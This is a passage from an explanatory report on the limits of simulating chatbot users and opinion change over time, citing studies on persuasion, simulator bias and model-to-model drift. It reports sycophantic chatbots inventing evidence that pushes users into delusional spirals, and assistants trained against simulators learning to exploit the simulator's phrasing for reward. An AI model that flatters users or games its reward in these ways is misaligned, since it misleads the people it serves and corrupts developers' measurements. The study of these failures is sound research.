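The effect of discussion on simulated opinions can also differ between untrained models. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, simulated groups of ten people discussing government subsidies for electric cars. One model played all ten, each from a one-sentence description. In each of 20 rounds, everyone wrote a statement, read the others' statements and answered the same six questions, which the researchers combined into a score from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour). In a control version, the simulated people answered the questions each round without writing or reading any statements.

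When five of the ten simulated people strongly supported subsidies and five strongly opposed them, none in the control version switched sides during the 20 rounds, whichever of the five models was used. Discussion had very different effects.

| Model | Spread of opinions, alone | Spread, with discussion | Average movement, alone | Average movement, with discussion | Still on own side after discussion |
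|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the two sides stayed apart, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme. With Claude Opus 5, the difference between the sides largely disappeared. A developer who tested each persona only by repeating the same questions would have found that all five models kept to their assigned side. That test resembles the side calls used to measure persona drift, and it would miss a weakness that appears when someone argues back.

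A researcher who asked whether discussion brings opponents together would therefore get opposite impressions from GPT-4.1 and Opus 5, although the personas, instructions and questions were identical. With milder personas, discussion reduced the final spread of opinions by 0.26 for GPT-4.1 but increased it by 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with the control version. For Opus 5 the difference was only 0.02, because its simulated people converged from a spread of 0.47 to 0.14 without reading any arguments, and without the control version this convergence would have looked like persuasion.

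The differences also seem to be fairly stable traits of the models. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues repeated the discussion with a four-day working week as the topic, and the models' final spreads correlated at 0.95 with those for electric cars, though they ran only three to five simulations per condition. Models from the same company can behave very differently. With the milder personas, discussion of car subsidies left a spread of 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. Upgrading the model that simulates people between two rounds of testing could therefore change the conclusion about a chatbot that had stayed the same.

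The simulated groups were fairly predictable. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted simple formulas to them, such as one in which each person moves towards the group's average but is pulled back to their original opinion. When the formulas predicted one round ahead from the true scores, their typical error was 0.05 to 0.09. When they started from the first round and built on their own predictions, it was 0.12 to 0.24, about 1.5 to 2.7 times as large. The errors grew over the 20 rounds but stayed limited. However, the formulas were predicting language models, which may behave more regularly than people.

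The study has no human discussions for comparison, so it can't show which model is the most realistic. Chuang and colleagues' participants converged only slightly, which counts against a model in which opposing camps disappear. However, those participants discussed other topics, and for a much shorter time. If Nora's developer simulated her with both GPT-4.1 and Opus 5, the same chatbot could appear to have almost no influence on her in one simulation and a great deal in the other. The developer would need data from people like Nora to tell which estimate was closer.

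## Whether people's opinions damp or amplify small differences

Even with a simulator that always predicted Nora's next move correctly from her true state of mind, a developer would have to supply her starting state, which no questionnaire can measure exactly. Two Noras could be almost identical, except that one slept badly and had a slightly gloomier first conversation with the chatbot. If people damp such differences, the two will soon be alike again. If people amplify them, one Nora may resign while the other stays, and the developer could not have known in advance which was the real one.

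If a gap of 0.001 between their leanings grows by 5% a day, it reaches 0.08 after 90 days. Measuring Nora's starting point ten times more precisely would delay an error of any given size by only 47 days.

The evidence on whether people's opinions damp or amplify small differences comes from comparing groups. Researchers have one group take part in a persuasive conversation and a similar group in an unrelated one, then check how long the difference between the groups' opinions lasts.

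### Persuasion that fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. AI systems argued for a position on British policy in chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated their opinions again. Right after the chat, the AI systems had moved these people's agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. By the follow-up, 1.9 points remained, or about 14%. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

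Much of this fading seems to happen early. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, and most of the resulting warmth towards Republicans was gone a week later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. If the effect faded by the same proportion every day, the growth factor would be about 0.97 per day, and less than a thousandth of the effect would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that far more of it remained. The experiments used different models and questions, but they suggest that most of a persuasive effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts.

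These effects faded after the persuasion had stopped, whereas Nora talks to her chatbot every day. If each conversation raises her leaning by 0.01 and the accumulated effect fades by 3% a day, she is 0.31 higher after 90 days. (Four-week trials of daily chatbot use, which a later section covers, test this more directly.)

An average also doesn't show how much each person changed. If 14% of an effect remains, everyone may have kept a seventh of their change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it. In the first case, the two Noras end up close together. In the second, they have a one-in-seven chance of staying as far apart as they were after the conversation.

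In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues found that people's opinions moved little even during the conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had the participant's personal details. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. The chatbot's stated position moved much more, by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

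This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks. With just over 80 people per group after exclusions, the results don't rule out that the standard chatbot changed ratings by nearly half a point more than the control condition did. The measure also ignores direction. If people in the control group moved in both directions while the chatbot moved everyone the same distance towards its side, the two groups would get the same score. The control group had also read a counterargument, so the experiment shows that debating a chatbot changed people's ratings about as much as reading and reflecting did, over a single session.

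### Persuasion that lasts

Some effects barely fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who had discussed something unrelated. Costello and colleagues contacted the participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from the level right after the chat. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

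So the growth factor was close to 1 for two months. It isn't clear why these changes lasted when most of the political ones faded. One possible reason is that the chatbot answered each person's own evidence about a factual claim, and someone who has learned why a piece of evidence is wrong may be unlikely to forget it. On government policy, people hear new arguments from both sides every week. But none of these experiments varied only the kind of belief. Nora's decision has elements of both, since she may remember a fact about her pension for months, while the effect of a pep talk may fade within days.

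In all the persuasion experiments, the chatbot had a fixed goal, so it pushed people with different starting opinions towards the same position. This tends to bring their opinions closer together. Everyday chatbots often agree with the user instead, which is known as sycophancy, and so push each person further in the direction they already lean. Jiang and colleagues' chatbot drifted towards its users' views even though it had started out opposing them.

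### How small differences grow

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on amplification. More than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Participants were randomly assigned either to see only the songs or to enter one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

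Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a few early downloads could make a large difference to the songs in between. The effect was stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

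In the music market, the amplification came from a crowd and a download counter. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that one user and one chatbot can produce it too, at least in theory. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure that a claim is true. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then gives her a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot chose the evidence impartially. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the side she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.

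With their settings, every piece of evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. If the chatbot always flatters her, the first round moves her from 50% to either 60% or 40%, depending only on which opinion she voiced. At 60%, she is more likely to voice the same side again and move further toward it. After all later rounds, a user whose first remark supports one side has about a 74% chance of ending up convinced of it. Two identical users who open with different remarks will most likely finish on opposite sides, each almost certain.

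Half of users end up at least 99% sure of the falsehood when the chatbot always flatters, and almost none do when it never flatters. Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true evidence, though it could still choose evidence that pleased the user, and they made the user aware that the chatbot might be flattering her. With either remedy, fewer users became convinced of the falsehood, but some still did even when both were used together.

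Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, make the tipping point explicit. They describe a belief by its log-odds, $H = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for someone at 50%. In the simplest version of their model, where the user has no bias towards either side,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H.$$

The first term is the push from the chatbot. Its strength $a$ is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes the flattery. The second term, with strength $r$, pulls the user back towards the middle. For small $H$, $\sinh H$ is close to $H$, so the right-hand side is roughly $(a - 2r)H$. A small tilt therefore dies away if $a$ is below $2r$ and grows if $a$ is above $2r$.

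The growth eventually stops because $\sinh H$ rises faster than $H$. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, Nora settles at 0.90 if she starts at 0.51 or 0.60, but at 0.10 if she starts at 0.49. So with the same person and the same chatbot, a difference of 0.02 across the midpoint grows to 0.80, while a difference of 0.09 on one side of it disappears. Undecided users, already the hardest to predict, are also the ones whose decisions a chatbot is most likely to change. Random noise makes the outcome even harder to predict. When Ghosh and colleagues started 50 noisy runs from almost exactly the middle, some ended at one extreme and some at the other.

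Neither group fitted its model to data from real people. The models show that amplification doesn't require a gullible or irrational user, but they can't show how often it happens or how many days it takes.

### Logs of real delusional conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected about 390,000 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people who came to believe that their chatbot was conscious or that they had made a revolutionary discovery in physics. They used a language model to label the messages, had humans check a sample, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the messages the users wrote.

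In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same data to estimate how long each message's influence lasts. In their statistical model, a delusional message raises the chance of further delusional messages from both sides, and the effect then decays. A chatbot message's influence on the user halves in about 0.8 user turns. The user's influence on the chatbot is stronger at first but halves in about 0.5 turns. Each side's influence on its own later messages lasts longer, halving in about 2.5 turns.

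Each of these influences, taken alone, dies out within a few messages. A delusion can keep going because new messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has gone, so the effects add up. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's own earlier messages contributed the most, by making it likely to continue in the same vein. That is mildly good news for Nora's developer, because the rollout uses the real chatbot.

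Mehta and colleagues' model fit much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. They acknowledge that this is evidence of timing, not cause. For example, a sleepless week could make both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies stranger. Testing for cause by trying to induce delusions would be unethical.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for estimating a growth factor. The participants had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample omits people who typed the same odd idea and soon forgot it. Even if almost everyone damps such ideas, a sample of people who didn't will make amplification look typical. Also, most of the conversations whose model is known were with GPT-4o, and other chatbots may behave differently.

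Moore and colleagues did find one way small differences might be amplified. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. If attachment leads people to talk more and talking more deepens the attachment, the number of turns depends on earlier turns. A 90-turn simulation of Nora would miss this because it assumes one conversation a day whatever happens.

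### How well anyone can predict one person

The growth factor is unknown, but how well the best available methods predict individuals can be measured. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received data on several thousand American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* that the best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% makes the typical error only 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average for every child. A simple statistical model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners.

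These teams worked before modern language models, but their data probably limited them more than their methods did, since very different methods gave similar results. This limit doesn't prove that small differences grew, because events after age nine, or facts that no survey recorded, would have the same effect on the scores. Which explanation is right hardly matters to Nora's developer, because a job offer that arrives on day 40 isn't in Nora's description either.

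Opinions are easier to predict than events. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current revision) then answered General Social Survey questions as each participant. The participants themselves took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

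Dividing a simulator's accuracy by the person's own consistency gives a normalised score, on which 100% means the simulator matches people as well as they match themselves. An earlier version of this work became known for a score of 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still quotes. The table applies the same division to the current averages.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Normalised score |
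|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that knows nothing about the individual already gets 75%. The interview covers half the distance between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. Adding surveys raises that to two thirds, which is a real achievement but well below 92%.

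The person's own consistency isn't an upper limit on a simulator's accuracy either. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random, two of her answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A simulator that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, and dividing that by 0.68 gives a normalised score of 118%. A simulator can therefore score near 100% overall and still make many avoidable mistakes, if it scores above 100% on questions where people waver and below 100% on those where they don't.

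The score also depends on what the simulation has to predict. On economic games with real money, the simulations that used interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, no better than the 0.27 of those using demographics alone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 from one occasion to the next. None of these tests involves a conversation that changes anyone's mind. A simulator could describe Nora perfectly on day one and still be unable to predict which way her opinion will move.

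### Weather and climate

Weather forecasters face a similar limit. Two almost identical states of the atmosphere lead to different weather within a couple of weeks, so forecasters can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now. They can still predict that July in London will be warmer than January, because the average temperature depends on the height of the sun and the warmth of the sea, and the small differences that determine a single afternoon's weather mostly cancel out.

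Outcomes for a group of people can also be predictable even when each person's outcome is not. In Chandra and colleagues' model with the constantly flattering chatbot, each user's final belief depends on chance, but the share of 10,000 users who end up deceived will almost certainly be within one or two percentage points of 50%. A developer who only needs to know how many people like Nora will resign may not need to predict whether Nora will.

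Survey simulations have had some success in predicting such shares. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained without any individual's records. On new questions from surveys in its training data, its predicted answer shares had a total variation error of 0.045, compared with 0.056 for using the national figure. The national figure was already close, so the average was fairly easy to get right. These were also opinions at one moment, with no chatbot trying to change them.

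Cancelling out requires the errors to be independent. If each user's forecast has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two users' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the error in the average of $N$ users has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, 10,000 users and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is 0.003. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.095, and adding more users hardly reduces it.

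One source of correlation is a bias in the simulator that affects every user alike, such as a language model being easily persuaded, much like wrong cloud physics in a climate model. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics gave biased averages and exaggerated the effects of experiments. Interviews and surveys together removed only about half of each distortion.

Real people can also share an influence. A song's popularity is an average over many listeners, but in the music market it was unpredictable because everyone in a world saw the same counter. Chatbot users mostly talk alone, which makes them more like the listeners who chose independently, but they talk to the same chatbot. If the flattering chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model opened every conversation with a question that led all users to voice the false side first, the share who end up deceived would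 rise from 50% to about 74%. A simulation that left out the opening question would be wrong by about 24 points, however many users it included.

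## How a new or newly trained assistant makes the errors worse

When developers replace or retrain a chatbot, they may change many things besides its opening question. They run simulations largely to learn how people will respond to a chatbot that nobody has used yet, but they fit the simulator to conversations with an older one. The new chatbot leads Nora into situations that don't appear in those conversations, where the simulator's one-step error is likely to be larger. If the new chatbot echoes her enthusiasm more than the old one did, it can also raise the growth factor, and an error that used to level off may keep growing.

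### Labels that contain the old assistant

To test a chatbot on a particular kind of user, developers often have another model read all of each recorded conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to predict the user's messages from the label and the history. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable User Simulation* that the old assistant may have caused the frustration by giving unhelpful answers. A simulator given that label can keep writing angry messages to a new assistant even when its answers are flawless. Similarly, if Nora's old chatbot kept listing the risks of resigning, the labeling model might label her "anxious about money", and the simulated Nora would worry just as much with a chatbot that never mentioned those risks.

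In their simplest example, an assistant recommends one of two items to each shopper. Shoppers buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of its shoppers bought something. If a developer labels those shoppers by whether they bought, then assigns the labels to simulated shoppers at the same rate, half of the simulated shoppers will buy no matter which item the assistant recommends. A new assistant that always recommends the better item should sell to 80% of shoppers, but the simulation still gives 50%.

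The mismatch can also grow from turn to turn. For each simulated message, let $\rho_t$ be the probability that a real user with the same label would write it to the new assistant, divided by the simulator's probability of writing it. The product of these ratios over a conversation, $W_T$, shows how far the simulator over- or under-represents that conversation. It averages 1 across simulated conversations, and a perfect simulator would give exactly 1 every time. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the variance of $\rho_t$ is at least $\eta$ at every turn, then

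$$\text{Var}(W_T) \geq (1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

The reason is that $\rho_t$ averages 1, so its mean square is at least $1 + \eta$, and each turn multiplies the mean square of $W$ by at least that much.

The paper illustrates $\eta$ with users who open with request A or request B equally often. With the old assistant, every A conversation and half of the B conversations succeed, so two thirds of successful conversations open with A. A stricter new assistant lowers the success rates to 50% and 10%, which raises A's share of the successes to five sixths. A simulator playing a "successful user" still opens with A two thirds of the time. The ratio of each request's share under the new assistant to its share in the simulation is 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125. If every turn contributed that much, the variance of $W$ would be about 1 after six turns and 40,000 after 90. A developer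 could try to correct the simulation by weighting each conversation by its $W$, but after 90 turns, some 40,000 simulated conversations would carry about as much information as one drawn from the correct distribution.

Even a simulator that had learned the old records perfectly would have this problem. But changing the assistant does not guarantee a positive $\eta$, although Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that any change does. If the new assistant differs only in ways that don't affect the label, every ratio stays at 1. The growth can also stop once it is clear how a conversation will end, because later messages then reveal little more about the label. Like total variation in the simulation lemma, $W$ compares the probabilities of whole conversations, so its variance can be very large even when the simulated Nora's leaning is nearly right.

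### Labels that change every turn

Tennenholtz and colleagues' main remedy is to replace the fixed label with a state that the simulator updates every turn. To prepare the training data, the labelling model reads each conversation only up to the current turn and records the user's mood, mental effort and unstated aim. The simulator learns to predict this state before writing each message, so the simulated user's frustration can build or fade in response to the new assistant. In some versions, the simulator also reads the new assistant's instructions.

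One study trained simulators on conversations between shoe shoppers and nine assistants, then tested them with four other assistants, one of which was instructed to be extremely brief. Real shoppers averaged 11.7 words per message with this brief assistant, and 11.9% of their conversations contained negative sentiment. The simulator with fixed labels averaged 25.4 words per message, and 26.8% of its conversations contained negative sentiment. The simulator given updated states and the assistant's instructions averaged 11.8 words, with negative sentiment in 12.2% of conversations.

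Two classifiers that predict the label from a partial conversation gave a direct estimate of $W$. One was trained on real conversations with the old assistants and the other on real conversations with the new ones. The table shows the variance of $W$.

| Simulator | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 5.14 |
| Fixed label, reads the assistant's instructions | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
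| Updated state | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Updated state, reads the assistant's instructions | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With fixed labels, the variance nearly tripled every turn. The best simulator's variance rose by only about 0.01 per turn, but $W$ doesn't measure beliefs, so this isn't the rate at which simulated beliefs drifted. If the variance compounded at 1% per turn, it would reach about 1.4 after 90 turns, which is mild. But the real conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, so the data don't support extrapolating that far.

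The comparison also favours the simulators with updated states, because for them $W$ refers to the states instead of the fixed label, and the theory then predicts a variance of zero. The total number of words a user writes is a fairer measure because it is defined the same way for every simulator. With fixed labels, the variance of this total was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times (95% interval 1.2 to 16.3) in conversations of six turns or more. The best simulator's variance stayed between 0.99 and 1.07 times the human figure.

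Updating the state helped less in general chatbot conversations, where Tennenholtz and colleagues didn't change the assistant. Updating shortened the average conversation from 7.4 turns to 4.8, close to the human average of 4.3. But real users refined their request step by step in 48% of conversations, compared with 29% for simulated users with fixed labels and 30% for those with updated states.

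The proof that updated states keep the error from growing assumes a simulator that predicts correctly after every history, including histories that only the new assistant would produce. This assumption removes the one-step error that starts the compounding in Nora's recursion. The proof also assumes that the same kind of people use both assistants and that their replies depend only on the conversation so far. In practice, a new assistant may attract different users, and Nora may trust it more because of something she read about it.

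Some evidence suggests that simulators can adapt to an unfamiliar assistant. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), people shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one, without knowing which. The researchers trained simulators only on conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the unhelpful one. A simulator that relied on instructions alone stayed unnaturally patient. One fine-tuned on the real conversations, and another that looked up similar real conversations at each turn, became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had. However, a trained classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations.

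### When both sides are models

In the real three months, a person writes every second message. In a rollout, the chatbot and the simulated Nora are both models. Each responds to the other's messages, and no outside input interrupts the habits they reinforce in each other.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation gradually moved towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call the region where such a conversation ends up an attractor. The same happened when the models discussed the topic without assigned sides, and selected models returned to similar regions in repeated runs.

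When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Ko and Geiping represented each final message as an embedding. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be where models $A$ and $B$ end up when each debates itself, and $m$ where $A$ ends up when it debates $B$. The pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2},$$

which is 0 if $A$ doesn't move towards $B$'s usual end point and 1 if it moves the whole way. The average pull was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. These values are rough, because random variation in $s_A$ makes $\alpha$ larger even when there is no pull.

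One of Ko and Geiping's tests can't show that the models' end regions are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the average squared spread of one model's messages, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the formula can't give less than 1, and two identical clouds of points would score 2. The values ranged from 1.5 to 4.1, with four of the eight models below 2.

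The text of the debates is better evidence of influence. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners began to do so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners flatter more. If Nora's developer used one of those three to simulate her, the chatbot might flatter the simulated Nora more than the real one, and the developer would blame the chatbot for flattery that the simulator caused.

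Assistants also drift on their own in long conversations. Ko and Geiping cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which models move away from their usual character, particularly when the conversation turns to the model itself or the user is emotionally vulnerable. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies, the exchange moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One suggested explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more, which would be a growth factor above 1. A simulation of Nora should include whatever drift the chatbot would show with her, but a simulator that is warmer or less vulnerable than she is would cause a different amount of drift.

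### Training against the simulator

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, which makes the errors systematically worse. Training searches for behaviour that scores well with the simulator, and behaviour can score well either because people would like it or because the simulator is wrong about them. The part of the improvement in score that comes from the simulator's errors is called model exploitation, and it vanishes with real people.

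Choosing the best of several versions is enough to make a chatbot look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions on simulated Noras. All are equally good for real people, but the simulator misjudges each one's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the winner's score will be 0.13 too high. With ten versions the figure is 0.08, and with 1,000 it is 0.16. If the versions' real quality varies as much as the simulator's errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real.

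Reinforcement learning searches much more widely, because every update moves the assistant towards behaviour that was just rewarded in simulation. Suppose the simulated Nora overreacts to encouragement, and training rewards the chatbot for making her feel confident. An ordinary chatbot might encourage her once a week, so the overreaction would barely affect the simulator's average error. Training would teach the chatbot to encourage her every day, so the simulator would make its worst error daily. The guarantee in Jiang's version of the simulation lemma doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the average error over the situations that actually arise, and training the chatbot changes those situations.

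*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a case of this in training tool-using assistants. One assistant trained with a simulated user at a low temperature, which makes a model's wording more predictable, and another trained with the same simulated user at a high temperature. The first earned higher rewards, and sooner, but it became worse at the tasks themselves as it learned to exploit the simulator's predictable phrasing.

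*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with real people. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulators, all built from one 14-billion-parameter model. One simulator was instructed to role-play a user, and another was fine-tuned on real users' messages. Conversations lasted up to five turns, and two other models scored each one to provide the reward. The table shows those scores, from 0 to 100, when the assistants later talked to different simulators.

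| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained on role-play | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned simulator that neither had met | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Both assistants had gained 20 to 22 points when tested with the simulator they trained with, so those scores did not show which had really improved. With the other simulators, the assistant trained on role-play kept only about 12 of its 20 points.

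Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, for at least five turns. At each turn, participants chose the better of two assistants' replies. The assistant trained on role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9%), so training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained version (54.3 to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained on role-play. On a benchmark of real users' requests, training on role-play did help slightly, with a win rate of 55.4%.

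In the user study, each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so the assistants often built on each other's work, and the study doesn't show how either would do alone over a long conversation. But when Suh and colleagues tested assistants separately with the fine-tuned simulator, one trained on a role-play simulator fell further behind as conversations grew longer. They compare this to the compounding errors of imitation learning. Increasing the role-play simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters didn't reliably improve the assistant, whereas larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants.

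Suh and colleagues acknowledge that even a fine-tuned simulator may stop being realistic as the assistant changes during training. They suggest, among other remedies, short rollouts that branch off from real conversations, which the next section covers. Making the simulated users more difficult may not solve the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes small assistants trained with "weak" simulated users. On one benchmark, their success fell less than other assistants' when the user became weak, but only because they did worse with strong users.

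### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulators can have large errors for training to exploit. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. Three people played the customer in each of 165 tasks, and each simulator played the customer in all 165. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

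Most of the general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were very short, compared with 29% for people. An agent trained with these simulated customers would get little practice at asking for a missing order number or calming someone down.

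By contrast, the agent did worse with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. An agent's success rate with simulators could therefore be close to its rate with people because of a mixture of excessive cooperation and confusion.

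Simulated customers were also too generous when they rated the agent. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for whether they would use it again. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated feedback uniformly more positive, but GPT-5.1 scored the agent 0.15 points lower than people did on whether it had completed the task. A developer who used these ratings as a reward could end up with an agent that people find robotic. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, isn't a reliable substitute, because people judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed this check.

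Zhou and colleagues tried to fix one simulator by giving it instructions about how people behave. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training may work better than instructions, since *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a clear gain on a τ-bench similarity score from training simulators to show varied, realistic behaviour.

The participants were playing assigned customers, so people who had really missed a flight might be even less patient. But people can also make an assistant's job easier. In *UserRL* (2025), models tended to do better in two games when five doctoral students replaced the simulated users, because the students sometimes gave hints.

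The size of the error also depends on who the user is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching simulators changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations understated the agent's success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so the two errors could cancel out in the overall rate.

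Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap widened with age. An agent trained on these simulations would get the least realistic practice with people it already served badly.

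## Methods that keep the error small

A developer can limit compounding error by stopping the simulation before the error builds up. Short runs can still be informative if each one starts from something that really happened.

### Short runs from real starting points

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots this way with a method they called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, in *When to Trust Your Model*. A controller acts in its environment, and the algorithm stores every state the robot reaches. The algorithm then fits a model to these records, picks stored states at random and runs the model forward from each one for $k$ steps. The controller trains on the results, then returns to the environment to collect more data. Suh and colleagues' suggestion for chatbots follows the same pattern. The simulation starts from a real conversation up to day 30, generates days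 31 to 33, then starts again from another real conversation.

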